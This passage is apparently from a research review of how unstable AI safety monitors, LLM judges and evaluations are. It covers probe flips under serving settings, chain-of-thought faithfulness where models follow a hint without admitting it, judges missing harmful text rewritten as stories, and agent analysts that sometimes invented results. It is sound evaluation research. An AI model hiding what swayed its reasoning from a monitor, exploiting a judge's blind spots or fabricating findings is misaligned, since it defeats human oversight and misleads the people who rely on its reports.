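The reply changed for about a fifth of the texts, and these texts accounted for about 96% of the changed verdicts at the twentieth token. How often the reply changed depended mostly on the number format. When the reply did change, the probe's verdict flipped in 12.5% to 15.8% of cases, whichever settings had caused the change.

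These probes classified film reviews as positive or negative and text messages as spam or not. The correct answer depended only on the prompt, so whenever a verdict changed, one of the two verdicts was wrong. A deception monitor judges the model's reply, so it should change its verdict if the model lies in one run and tells the truth in the next. The 12.9% is therefore not an estimate of a safety monitor's error rate.

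### Padding, neighbours and compression

Some serving choices have much larger effects than batch size. Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026), in *Same Text, Different Prediction*, trained 180 text classifiers and varied their serving settings. The largest effect came from padding, the filler tokens that bring all the texts in a batch to the same length. Varying the padded length changed about 10% of labels, all in classifiers based on GPT-2. These classifiers put the filler before the text and number tokens from the start of the filler, so adding filler shifts the position of every real word. Numbering only the real tokens, in both training and use, removed the effect. No labels changed with Qwen3, which represents positions differently, so many current models probably don't have this problem.

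One kind of 8-bit arithmetic sets its rounding scale from the whole batch, so a classifier's label for one text can depend on the other texts in the batch. Changing which other texts were included changed up to about 3.7% of the labels from the most sensitive type of classifier.

Kasa and colleagues also prove a limit on which labels can change. Let $m$ be the gap between the probabilities of the two leading classes, and let $d$ be the total amount of probability that moves between classes when the setting changes. The leading class can lose at most $d$ and its rival can gain at most $d$, so the label is safe if

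$$m>2d.$$

A monitor that gives "harmful" a probability of 0.7 and "harmless" 0.3 has a gap of 0.4, so its verdict can't change unless at least 0.2 of the probability shifts from "harmful" to "harmless". An operator can therefore recheck only the cases with small gaps. In one test, recomputing the 22% of cases with the smallest gaps caught all 44 labels that had changed.

Compressing a model so that it takes fewer resources to run has a similar effect to coarser rounding. In *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026), one compressed version of a 27-billion-parameter model changed 1,000 decisions, or 3.2%. The number of correct answers changed by only six, because 436 answers went from right to wrong and about as many went the other way. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) had already reported this pattern for many compression methods. Most of them kept accuracy within 1% of the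 original model's but changed a significant share of individual answers.

### Is retraining worse than a busy server?

Retraining changed more verdicts than changes in serving conditions did, but the two studies had very different tasks, which may explain part of the gap. Two retrained toxicity classifiers disagreed on about 7% to 8% of posts, while changes in serving conditions altered 0.08% of probe verdicts at the prompt and 2.8% at the twentieth token of the reply. Many of the toxicity test posts came from datasets designed to defeat classifiers, whereas the prompt probes were about 86% accurate on film reviews and 98% or more on spam.

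Khatri never varied the training seed, so the two causes can't be compared within that study. The study also used no safety data and only small batches. Khatri expects safety probes to be more sensitive because they are used on harder cases and at low false-positive rates.

*Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* (2026) compares reruns with seed changes in the same experiment, though the seed does not affect training. On a server that batches requests, rerunning security tests of four AI agents with the same seed changed 1.4% to 6.3% of verdicts. Changing the seed changed 6.7% to 15.1%, but some of those changes must come from the server.

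A study that varies only the seed can also miss much of the multiplicity. A fully trained logistic regression doesn't depend on the seed, but it would change with a slightly different set of training examples. Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, show this with artificial data in which half the cases can't be predicted better than by a coin flip. They trained 10,000 decision trees on the same examples with various settings and seeds, and the trees behaved much alike even on those cases. Only 200 trees, each trained on a random resample of the examples, revealed far more of the true uncertainty.

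The two causes also look different to a user. A retrained monitor gives a post the same verdict every time until the next release, whereas under changing server load the same post could get two verdicts within a minute.

### What agreement and kappa reveal

AUROC can fail to show any of this because it measures how often a monitor ranks a deceptive response above an honest one, regardless of which responses it gets right. Suppose D1 and D2 are deceptive responses and H1 and H2 are honest. From most to least suspicious, monitor A ranks them D1, H1, D2, H2, and monitor B ranks them D2, H2, D1, H1. Each monitor orders three of the four deceptive-honest pairs correctly, so both have an AUROC of 0.75. If each flags its top two, A flags D1 and H1 while B flags D2 and H2, so they disagree about every response despite being equally accurate.

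The simplest remedy is to compare verdicts case by case and report the share that agree, $p_o$. This can look misleadingly high when both monitors rarely flag anything. Cohen's kappa corrects for $p_e$, the agreement expected if each monitor kept its overall flagging rate but chose cases at random:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}.$$

Suppose two monitors each flag 10 of 1,000 conversations, and 5 of those are the same. They agree on 990 conversations, or 99%. Chance alone would give $0.01^2+0.99^2=98.02\%$ agreement, so kappa is only 0.49. Half of the users flagged by one monitor would not have been flagged by the other.

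In the serving experiment, kappa fell from 0.999 at the prompt to 0.941 at the twentieth token, while AUROC changed by at most 0.0005. At that token, 6,671 verdicts changed in one direction and 6,813 in the other, so the effects on accuracy largely cancelled out. The verdicts were still stable by the standards of most choices in monitoring. The probes' scores had a correlation of 0.961 between runs, and the verdicts that changed were mostly close calls.

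Even a small flip rate can affect many people when flags are rare. If a monitor flags 1% of a million daily requests and 0.076% of its verdicts change, evenly in both directions, about 380 of the 10,000 flags would disappear and 380 other requests would be flagged. The actual number would depend on how many requests score close to the threshold.

High agreement does not mean the verdicts are right. Two identical copies of a bad monitor have a kappa of 1, and the ToxiGen classifiers agreed with each other on most of their mistakes.

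### A flagged user, an appeal, an audit

An operator who only wants to estimate how much misuse a service receives can usually rely on the average. Individual verdicts matter when someone acts on them, for instance by suspending an account. If the user appeals, running the same monitor again is a poor check. It will probably repeat the verdict, even if that verdict was an accident of its training run, and if the verdict changes, the reason may be rounding. Review by a person or an independently trained monitor would provide more information.

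The user also has no way to tell that a verdict was arbitrary, since that requires comparing several models. Gomez and colleagues argue that restricting speech because of an arbitrary verdict violates freedom of expression and due process, even if the verdict is correct. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) describes a similar problem in lending, where a rejected applicant may reasonably object that an equally accurate model would have approved the loan.

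A human check is most likely to help in cases where a second model would have given a different verdict, so those cases deserve attention even though switching monitors would just move some mistakes to other people. There may not be many such cases. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) finds that even in a large set of equally good models, predictions can conflict far less than a worst-case analysis suggests, because they overlap.

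Frohnapfel and colleagues propose measuring the problem separately for each person. If $n_1$ of $M$ comparably accurate models flag a case and $n_0$ do not, its conflict ratio is

$$c=\frac{\min(n_1,n_0)}{M}.$$

A split of 5 to 30 gives 0.14, and an even split gives the maximum of 0.5. An operator could send cases with a high ratio to a human reviewer. They argue that this would also help providers comply with the EU AI Act, which requires documentation of a high-risk system's accuracy for "specific persons". They had no case law to test that reading, and many misuse monitors may fall outside the Act's high-risk category.

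To reproduce a flag, an auditor needs the saved reply as well as the prompt, because regenerating the reply may produce different text. The auditor also needs to know the batch size and number format, or use settings such as fp32, which gave identical verdicts across batch sizes in Khatri's tests. If an LLM judge made the original decision, the audit may need repeated runs, since *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) found that a judge's overall score can stay stable while the list of failed items changes.

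## LLM judges and other scoring rules

Rerunning an LLM judge shows whether its verdicts are consistent, but not whether another reasonable judge would give the same verdicts. Computing an error rate requires a rule that labels each response, for example as "harmful" or "honest". The rule may be a list of keywords, a program that finds the letter in a multiple-choice answer, a small trained classifier or a prompted language model. Changing only this rule can change the result, even when the model and all its responses stay the same. For example, the uncertainty probe's score fell from 0.69 to −0.08 when a different method graded the answers.

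### How a judge's errors enter a score

Suppose a fraction $p$ of a model's responses are harmful. A judge catches a fraction $t$ of the harmful responses and wrongly flags a fraction $f$ of the harmless ones. The measured rate of harm is

$$q=pt+(1-p)f=f+p(t-f).$$

If the share of harmful responses the judge catches, $t$, and the share of harmless responses it wrongly flags, $f$, are the same for every model, its errors change the measured gaps between models but not the models' ranking, as long as $t$ is larger than $f$. Comparisons become unreliable when these rates differ between models. Suppose two models both give harmful responses 10% of the time, and the judge wrongly flags 5% of the harmless responses from each. It catches 90% of the first model's harmful responses but only 64% of the second's, because the second writes in a different style. The measured rates are then 13.5% and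 10.9%, so the second model looks safer even though both are equally harmful.

The formula assumes that "harmful" has one meaning. If two judges use different definitions, each has its own $p$, and both results can be correct.

### Does the reasoning admit the hint?

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitor can read that reasoning for signs of trouble. This only works if the reasoning mentions what influenced the answer. To test whether it does, researchers add a hint that points to a wrong answer, then check whether a model that follows the hint acknowledges it. They define faithfulness as the share of these cases in which the model acknowledges the hint.

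*Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) applied three classifiers to the same 10,276 cases, in which 12 open-weight models had switched to the hinted answer. The first classifier is a list of 38 text patterns, such as "the professor suggested". The second has three language models vote on every case the patterns miss. The third is Claude Sonnet 4, which is meant to count a hint only if the reasoning treats it as a reason for the answer. Overall faithfulness was 74.4% with the first classifier, 82.6% with the second and 69.7% with the third.

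The table compares the second and third classifiers for each type of hint. (Young also lists rates for the patterns alone, but they average to about 82%, which does not match the overall 74.4%.)

| Hint | Cases | Patterns plus vote | Sonnet | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestion from someone such as a professor | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% | 0.06 |
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% | 0.11 |
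| Metadata attached to the question | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% | 0.36 |
| Information about the grader | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% | 0.42 |
| Unethical information | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% | 0.35 |

For the first type of hint, there were 883 cases where only the patterns and vote found an acknowledgement, and 2 where only Sonnet did. In a typical disputed case, the model notes that the professor suggested B, works through the problem and reports that it also arrives at B. The text patterns match because the response mentions the professor, but Sonnet treats the mention as incidental.

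Young considers both readings defensible, and they suit different purposes. A mention of the hint is enough for an operator who wants to know that something in the prompt might have swayed the model, but not for someone who wants to rely on the model's stated reasons. Sonnet's verdict seems better for the second purpose, because the model changed its answer after the hint appeared, so its claim to have reached B independently is probably false.

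Other disagreements look more like plain errors. In one metadata case, the model wrote that an answer seemed most consistent with "the expected format". Sonnet counted this as an implicit reference to the hint, but the patterns did not match it. The phrase could easily be unrelated to the hint.

The choice of classifier also changes which hints look most worrying. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), the study that produced the data, used Sonnet's labels for its headline results. It reported that models acknowledged sycophancy hints, such as the professor's suggestion, less often than most other types. According to the labels from the patterns and vote, models acknowledged these hints more often than any other type in the table.

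The models' rankings also changed. Qwen3.5-27B came first with the patterns and vote (98.9%) but seventh with Sonnet (68.3%), while OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth (71.9%) to third (81.0%). The rank correlation between the two orderings was 0.67, with a wide 95% confidence interval (0.16 to 0.90) because there were only 12 models.

Most of the disagreement involves Qwen3.5-27B and OLMo-3.1-32B. The published rates put 15 of the 66 pairs of models in a different order, and 11 of those 15 include at least one of the two. The other ten models keep nearly the same order, and Seed-1.6-Flash comes last either way. Part of Qwen's fall may come from its mix of hints. Each model is scored only on cases where a hint changed its answer, so the rate for a model that often followed the professor hint would fall more with Sonnet as the judge.

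Comparisons between papers are even less reliable. DeepSeek-R1 scored 94.8% with the patterns and vote, and 74.8% with Sonnet. Other researchers had earlier reported 39%, but they also used different prompts and a different version of the model, so the classifier may explain only part of the gap.

### Judges of harmful output

Judges of harmful output can have similar problems even when people agree on the right label. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) took 100 human-labeled responses, half of them harmful, and had a language model rewrite them in three styles. New human labels matched the old ones at least 99% of the time, so the rewriting barely changed how harmful the responses were. The table shows the share of harmful responses that each of four open-weight judges missed.

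| Judge | Original | Bullet points | News report | Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| ShieldGemma | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Llama Guard | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| WildGuard | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.12 |

The largest increase in false-negative rate is 0.24, for the HarmBench judge on stories. It missed 12 more of the 50 harmful responses, while WildGuard missed only five more. The HarmBench judge's false-positive rate also fell on stories, from 0.22 to 0.14, so the style seems to have made it more likely to label any response safe, much as a higher threshold would. Llama Guard missed no more harmful responses as stories than as originals, but it wrongly flagged three more harmless ones.

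Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, compared two of the most common judges, HarmBench and StrongREJECT, on about 5.27 million responses that researchers had tried to make harmful. The gap between the judges varied with the model that wrote the responses (biases of up to 24%) and with the method of attack (up to 25%). It differed clearly even among four models built from the same base model, Mistral 7B. The judges' error rates therefore can't both have been constant across models, so at least one judge would make some comparisons unfair, though these results can't show which one.

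*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) provides human labels for more than 6,400 responses from four open-weight models under five attack methods. On a balanced subset of 2,746 responses, four judges did little better than chance. One judge's AUROC on responses from Llama 3.1 8B was between 0.48 and 0.64, depending on the attack, so changing its threshold would not have helped much.

People in the audit labelled only responses that StrongREJECT had already flagged, which excluded the plain refusals that are easy to judge. Suppose 900 of 1,000 responses are obvious refusals, and a judge labels all of those correctly but labels the other 100 at random. Its accuracy would be 95% overall but 50% on the hard cases. The audit therefore doesn't contradict earlier studies that found high agreement between judges and people. Its result is still serious for attack research, because the flagged responses are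 the ones that count as successes.

False alarms matter most when an attack gets many tries. If a judge wrongly flags a fraction $f$ of harmless responses, and the errors are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in $n$ tries is

$$1-(1-f)^n.$$

If a judge has a false-positive rate of 0.1% and its errors are independent, the probability of at least one false positive reaches 63% after 1,000 tries. One method in the audit made up to 10,000 tries per request. In one comparison, it had the highest reported success rate, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that people also called harmful. This correction can lower the rates too much because it treats each request as having only one flagged response. If a fifth of flagged responses are truly harmful and a request has ten of them, the probability that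 at least one is harmful is 89%, again assuming independence.

Adding more judges did not solve the problem. For some requests, the four judges were nearly unanimous and mostly wrong. One judge was right on only 17% of the responses that the other three all got wrong.

Some of these shared errors could arise because the labellers and judges defined "harmful" differently. The human labellers counted a response as harmful if the model complied, even if it complied only partially and with caveats, or if its instructions would not work. A judge that counts only usable instructions as harmful would label such responses differently. The judges were also fairly small specialised models, so the result may not hold for today's strongest models.

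### Changing the format and the scoring rule

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six leading models from early 2026 on four safety benchmarks. These measure social bias (BBQ), whether a model repeats common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), whether it agrees with a user's opinions (sycophancy), and whether it refuses harmful requests without refusing harmless ones that sound similar. The benchmarks test models rather than monitors, but scoring either involves the same choices.

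Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds, which are programs that call a model several times to complete a task. The ReAct scaffold lets the model reason and use simple tools in a loop. The multi-agent scaffold adds a critic. The map-reduce scaffold splits a question into parts, has the model answer each part separately and combines the answers.

Gringras registered the hypotheses, scoring rules and main statistical model before collecting data, and lists the later changes. One change added a new sycophancy benchmark because the original questions turned out to test factual knowledge. After exclusions, the main study had 60,112 scored responses.

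In a smaller experiment, five of the models answered the same 220 questions in two formats. Gringras fixed the plan in advance but treats the experiment as exploratory. The table shows the percentage of safe or correct answers.

| Benchmark | Questions | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 70 | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 30 | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
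| BBQ | 60 | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| Facts about AI | 10 | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 50 | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

Apart from the ten questions about AI, the gaps are about 5 to 20 percentage points. On sycophancy, the format also changed which model looked best. GPT-5.2 led on multiple choice (57.1% against 42.1% for Claude Opus 4.6), but Opus led on open-ended questions (75.0% against 60.0%).

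The format and the scoring rule changed together in this experiment. A program extracted the letter from multiple-choice answers, while an LLM judge graded the open-ended ones. A lenient judge could explain part of the gaps. The drop on MMLU shows the judge was not lenient on everything, but the judge used different instructions for each benchmark, so it could have been lenient on sycophancy and strict on MMLU.

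Gringras also compared two scoring rules on identical responses. For the refusal benchmark, one rule searched for keywords typical of refusals and the other used Gemini 3 Flash as a judge. Their kappa over 11,622 responses was only 0.35. Of five exploratory findings, keyword scoring would have created, reversed or overstated four:

- An apparent 28.6-point collapse in agreement disappeared when the LLM judge scored the responses.
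- A 14.2-point fall for DeepSeek on borderline requests became a 3.6-point rise.
- The rate at which parts of a split-up task leaked information fell from 39.3% to 4.4%.
- A division of the models into three distinct types held only for clear-cut requests.

The fifth finding, that map-reduce reduces needless refusals, was about the same with either rule (15.3 points with keywords and 13.7 with the judge).

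The LLM judge is imperfect but probably more accurate here, because keyword matching can misclassify a long, explanatory refusal as partial compliance. A second judge, Opus, agreed with the LLM judge on about 95% of the responses checked, but GPT-5.2 reached a kappa of only 0.49 with it on a sample of about 50. Nobody compared either scoring rule with human labels.

Even extracting the letter of a multiple-choice answer involves choices. Llama 4 often discusses several options before settling on one, and taking the last valid letter in its response instead of the first raised its accuracy on BBQ from 76.7% to 93.0%. On the multiple-choice benchmarks, Opus loses 14.7 points under map-reduce if the analyst counts unreadable answers as unsafe, and 10.7 if the analyst leaves them out.

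In a side test of commercial agent software, the scoring program looked for a capital letter as the answer and sometimes picked the "I" in phrases such as "I can determine that". This bug widened the gap between two products to 48 points, compared with 15 after a fix. The error could easily have been published, but Gringras found it by reading the raw responses. The specification curve didn't reveal it, and a multiverse analysis can't be expected to reveal an error that affects every specification in the same way.

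### What stayed stable

Across the four benchmarks, models gave safe answers 75.9% of the time when asked directly and 68.6% of the time under map-reduce, a drop of 7.3 points. The registered plan listed 29 analytic choices. Gringras's main specification curve varies three of them (which benchmarks to include, which models to include and how to treat unreadable answers). This gives 18 specifications, and map-reduce significantly lowered the odds of a safe answer in all of them. A wider curve has 384 specifications, of which 256 include map-reduce. Map-reduce lowered the odds in 249 of those 256, and the decrease was significant in 233.

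The other two scaffolds, ReAct and multi-agent, each lowered the safe rate by 0.8 points. The ReAct effect was statistically significant in 12 of the 18 specifications, and the multi-agent effect in 15. Both effects were within the 2-point margin that Gringras had registered as too small to matter.

The 7.3-point drop is less general than these counts suggest. Map-reduce lowered scores by about 19 points on TruthfulQA and 8 on BBQ, but it barely changed sycophancy overall and improved results on the refusal benchmark. Some of the 18 specifications leave out sycophancy or refusals, but all of them include TruthfulQA. Judging by the published results for each benchmark, leaving out TruthfulQA would shrink the overall drop to between 1 and 2 points. The benchmarks also define safety differently, so the specifications do not all estimate the same quantity.

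The average also doesn't show that individual models were affected in opposite directions. On the same sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Opus's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

Part of the drop occurs because map-reduce splits up multiple-choice questions, and the answer options rarely reach the model calls that work on the parts. In a test on 200 questions from TruthfulQA and BBQ, putting the options back recovered between 40% and 91% of the loss for four models, but none of it for Llama 4. An operator who uses this scaffold would still see the lower scores, but they are weak evidence that the model itself has become less safe.

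Comparing versions of the study also shows how stable its results are. Gringras's earlier blog post *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, written before the end of March 2026, reported a BBQ format gap of 16.2 points, compared with 4.8 in the October version of the paper. The gap shrank because the multiple-choice score rose from 83.0% to 94.3% while the open-ended score stayed at 99.2%. The drop under map-reduce was 7.3 points in both versions.

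### What human labels can settle

Two scoring rules can disagree because they measure different things or because they make different errors in measuring the same thing, and the pattern of disagreement often isn't enough to tell which. For example, the split of 883 to 2 on the professor's hints would look the same whether Sonnet was applying a different definition or missing acknowledgements.

Human labels can show which rule better fits a stated definition, and this takes fewer labels than it might seem. If two rules disagree on a fraction $d$ of cases, and rule A is right in a fraction $a$ of those disagreements, then

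$$\text{accuracy}_A-\text{accuracy}_B=d(2a-1).$$

Cases where the two rules agree don't affect the difference in their accuracy. On the professor's hints, the disagreement rate $d$ is 43.5%. If people sided with Sonnet in 70 of 100 randomly chosen disagreements, Sonnet would be about 17 percentage points more accurate, with a standard error of about 4 points. Estimating either rule's overall accuracy would still require checking some cases where they agree, since both can be wrong.

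The labellers would first need to know which question to answer. If asked whether the reasoning mentions the hint, they would probably side with the patterns and vote in most disputed cases. If asked whether the reasoning presents the hint as a reason for the answer, they would probably side with Sonnet. The labels would then show how well each classifier answers its own question, but not which question a monitor needs answered. The labellers would also see only the written reasoning, so they couldn't tell whether the model depended on the hint. Finding that out takes an experiment, such as running the model with and without the hint.

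Human labels settle more when the definition is not in dispute. In the rewriting experiment, they showed that the harm had stayed the same, so the extra misses by the HarmBench judge were errors. Labels can also correct a measured rate. Rearranging the earlier formula gives

$$p=\frac{q-f}{t-f}.$$

For the two models in that example, measured rates of 13.5% and 10.9% both become 10%. This requires labels for unflagged responses too, because $t$ depends on how many harmful responses the judge missed.

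Beyer and colleagues recommend reporting results from several judges and checking about 100 responses by hand for each new attack or defence. A check of that size has a margin of error of up to 10 percentage points, so it can reveal a bias of 24 points but not one of 5. The check also has to cover each model in a comparison, since a judge that works well on one model's responses may do badly on another's.

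## Many-analysts studies with people and with AI agents

Researchers who plan a multiverse analysis can only include the choices they think of. A many-analysts study avoids this limit by letting each analyst work as they think best. Some analysts will make choices that neither the organisers nor the original authors considered. They may also notice that an option everyone else accepted is a mistake.

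The price is a much smaller number of analyses. If a fraction $p$ of competent analysts would choose a certain option, the probability that at least one of $n$ analysts chooses it is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If one analyst in ten would choose an option, the chance that at least one analyst chooses it is 41% in a group of five and 95% in a group of 29.

### Red cards in soccer

The best-known example is *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues, 2018), in which 29 teams used the same data to test whether soccer referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. The data covered 2,053 players from the top divisions of four European countries and the 3,147 referees they had met during their careers.

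The teams' estimated odds ratios ran from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. A value of 1 means that skin tone makes no difference, and values above 1 mean more red cards for darker-skinned players. Twenty teams found a statistically significant positive effect and nine found no significant effect, which gives a flip rate of 44%. Most estimates were closer together than the full range suggests. Nineteen of the 29 lie between 1.18 and 1.42, and the highest is very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.11 to 78.66.

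The teams used 21 of the 16,384 possible combinations of 14 control variables. The analysts' expertise, their prior beliefs and their colleagues' ratings of their work did not explain why the results differed.

In the teams' discussion afterwards, a team leader noticed that some teams may have found no significant effect because they controlled for each player's club and league. The dataset listed only the current ones, but the red cards came from a player's whole career, so the controls were wrong for many players who had moved. Silberzahn and colleagues asked the ten teams that had used these variables to rerun their models without them and let the teams decide which version to keep. A grid that treated both versions as defensible would have recorded the difference as ordinary instability.

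### One hundred published claims

The soccer question could be unusually sensitive to analysts' choices. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (Aczel, Szaszi and Clelland, *Nature*, April 2026) examines how typical such disagreement is, using a stratified random sample of 100 studies published between 2009 and 2018. At least five analysts tested one claim from each study on the original data, and the paper reports 504 reanalyses.

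The effect size was within 0.05 of the original in 34% of the reanalyses and within 0.20 in 57%, measured in Cohen's d, which expresses the difference between two means in standard deviations. Conclusions were more stable than effect sizes. 74% of the reanalyses reached the original conclusion, 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite effect.

By coincidence, 34% is also the share of claims that every reanalyst supported. If each reanalysis had an independent 74% chance of supporting the claim, all five would do so only about 22% of the time. The higher observed share suggests that some claims hold up under almost any reasonable analysis, while others are fragile.

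The average effect fell from 0.73 in the original papers to 0.49 in the reanalyses. Aczel and colleagues can't tell whether the original authors favoured large effects or the reanalysts favoured small ones. The reanalysts had read the original papers, which could have led them to copy the published method or to look for something new. The sample excluded studies whose results could not be reproduced with the original procedure, so the wider literature may be less robust than these figures suggest.

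### AI agents as analysts

In Menkveld and colleagues' 2024 study, 164 finance teams tested six hypotheses about stock trading, which took about 27 person-years of work. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) repeated the design with 150 AI agents, language models that write and run their own code. The experiment cost $1,558 and took about 25 hours.

Each agent tested six hypotheses about how trading in a large American stock fund had changed between 2015 and 2024. Agents that measured trading volume in dollars found growth of 6.1% a year, and those that counted shares found a decline of 4.6%. This choice accounted for 95% of the variance in the volume results. The fund's price rose over the period, so both results can be true, and a more precise question would have prevented most of the disagreement.

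The choices also depended heavily on which model ran the agent. To measure market efficiency, 87% of the agents running Claude Sonnet used one family of statistics, while all those running Claude Opus used another. In a further test, 34 of 35 OpenAI Codex agents counted shares, compared with 60 of the 150 Claude agents. The middle half of the volume estimates spanned 10.7 percentage points among the Claude agents and 1.7 among the Codex agents. A study that used only Codex would have found the volume result fairly stable.

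The same thing happens when agents train machine-learning models, which is closer to building a monitor. In *1GC-7RC* (2026), seven coding agents each trained a small language model. Three used components found in newer models, and the other four tuned an older standard design. The three that used newer components all ran in the same agent program, OpenCode, so either OpenCode or the models it ran could explain the pattern.

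Repeated runs of one model still add some information. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) found that a model's data analysis can differ between runs with identical settings.

### Do agents vary as much as people?

Agents did not all reach the same answer in any of these studies, but the studies differ on whether agents vary as much as people. Gao and Xiao found that their agents used a narrower range of methods than the human teams. All 150 agents fitted a trend line by ordinary least squares, and none used the relative-change method that 58% of the human teams had chosen. This may be partly because the instructions specified an average change per year.

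*Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026) supports the same conclusion. On the soccer data, 86% of agents and 76% of human teams leaned towards "yes". The agents' answers formed two tight clusters, a moderate yes and a weak no, while the human answers were spread more evenly.

In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) conclude that agents match or exceed the diversity of human analysts. They ran Claude Code and Codex 20 times each on survey data from a study by Breznau and colleagues, in which 73 human teams tested whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. The table compares the agents with 20 of those teams.

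| | Human teams | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models fitted | 342 | 1,058 | 359 |
| Significant negative effect | 22.1% | 19.3% | 23.4% |
| No significant effect | 58.5% | 76.8% | 60.8% |
| Significant positive effect | 19.4% | 3.8% | 15.8% |
| Median similarity of two models from the same group | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| Teams or runs that included Eastern Europe | 25% | 10% | 5% |

Codex matches the human teams in the number of models and the mix of results, but its models are much more alike. Similarity is measured as the number of decisions two models share, divided by the number of distinct decisions made in either. Claude Code's models are as varied as the human ones by this measure, but it rarely found a significant positive effect.

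The agents also explored different options than people did. Alizadeh and colleagues coded 174 decisions for each model, and no agent's model matched a human one on all of them. Most of Claude Code's plans included refitting the model with one country left out at a time, which no human plan mentioned. But a quarter of the human teams used multilevel models that allow for differences between countries and years, compared with one Claude Code run and no Codex runs. Agents can therefore add to a human study, but they can't show the full range of what people would do.

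Familiarity with published work may narrow the agents' choices further. In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 reanalyse 82 of the studies that human analysts had already reanalysed for Aczel and colleagues. The model's effect sizes correlated at 0.46 with the original results but only 0.11 with the average human reanalysis.

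The model was given each original paper, so it may have just followed the published method. But on a larger set of 169 studies, it came within 0.05 of the original effect almost as often with only the abstract (22%) as with the full paper (24%). It may have memorized some papers during training, or the data and the claim may have been enough to suggest a similar analysis. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) lists the same problem as a limitation, because it has no test that separates recall from independent analysis.

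Gao and Xiao found that extra agents mostly rediscovered the same options, so they asked one agent to list as many options as it could for a planned grid and another to judge which were valid. When they applied this method to ten published management papers, the choices most likely to overturn a conclusion were mostly ones not discussed in the papers.

### Beliefs and instructions in the prompt

In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026), agents built on four language models analysed three datasets under five different prompts. The most sceptical prompt described the hypothesis as probably false. The most confirmation-seeking prompt instructed the agent to find the strongest possible support by any means short of fabricating data. The share of agents that judged the hypothesis to be supported differed between these two prompts by 34 percentage points on a political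 survey and by 66 points on an experiment about AI assistance for programmers.

Most of that gap comes from the instruction to search for support. When the prompts differed only in whether the agent expected the hypothesis to be true, the shift was modest.

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, found a larger effect from belief alone. They gave agents a short paragraph stating a view for or against immigration, then told them to analyse the immigration data rigorously. The two groups' average estimates differed by 0.020, or 72% of the gap between human teams with opposing views. A gap of 0.008 remained even after the researchers shuffled the data so that immigration had no real link to attitudes.

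The 72% applies only to the size of the estimates. The gap in Z statistics (each estimate divided by its standard error) was 5.7 between the two groups of agents and 0.6 between the human groups. The agent groups therefore differed much more in statistical significance than the human groups did.

Alizadeh and colleagues used data from the same survey programme and found no such effect. When they told agents to believe that immigration strongly reduces support for social policy, the average estimate moved only from −0.008 to −0.007 for both Claude Code and Codex.

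Differences in design could explain much of this disagreement. Miao and colleagues compared two opposing beliefs, whereas Alizadeh and colleagues compared one belief with a neutral prompt. Miao's agents also fitted 100 models over ten rounds and then chose one to report. The gap was close to zero in the first round, widened as the agents saw more results, and widened again when they chose which model to report. Alizadeh and colleagues averaged all the models in each run, which would hide most of the effect of that choice. The two studies also used different language models, and nobody has tested which of these differences matters most.

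A prompt can also change an agent's conclusion without much changing its estimates. When Alizadeh and colleagues told agents to select the results that best fitted the hypothesis, the number of runs supporting it rose from 2 of 20 to 18 for Claude Code, but only from 3 to 5 for Codex. Claude Code's estimates barely changed, but it more often failed to specify in advance what would count as support.

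This may be why Holtdirk and colleagues found that prompt framing mattered little. They measured how often the model's effect size came close to the original, which would not detect a change like Claude Code's. This rate differed by only 4 percentage points between the confirmatory and critical prompts.

### Wrong analyses and what auditing removes

Some of the spread between analysts comes from errors. In Bertran and colleagues' pilot runs, some agents invented results and others repeated the published soccer finding instead of analysing the data. In the main experiment, a language model audited every run, including its code and intermediate output, and 67% of the 4,946 runs passed.

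The audit rejected 21% to 23% of runs with the sceptical, neutral and enthusiastic prompts, and more than half of those with the two confirmation-seeking prompts. Excluding the rejected runs narrowed the gap between the prompts but did not close it. On the political survey, the estimates that passed still ranged from negative to positive. The auditor was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which also had the lowest rejection rate among the analyst models (18%). It may have produced better analyses, or it may have been lenient when auditing work like its own.

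Miao and colleagues compared their AI reviewer with human experts. The AI reviewer passed 86% of 160 analyses, and a majority of three human experts passed 78% of a sample of 40. The AI reviewer and the human majority agreed on 70% of the sample, which is about how often two reviewers with those pass rates would agree if their verdicts were unrelated. The human experts did not agree closely with each other either. Passing the AI review is therefore weak evidence that an analysis is sound.

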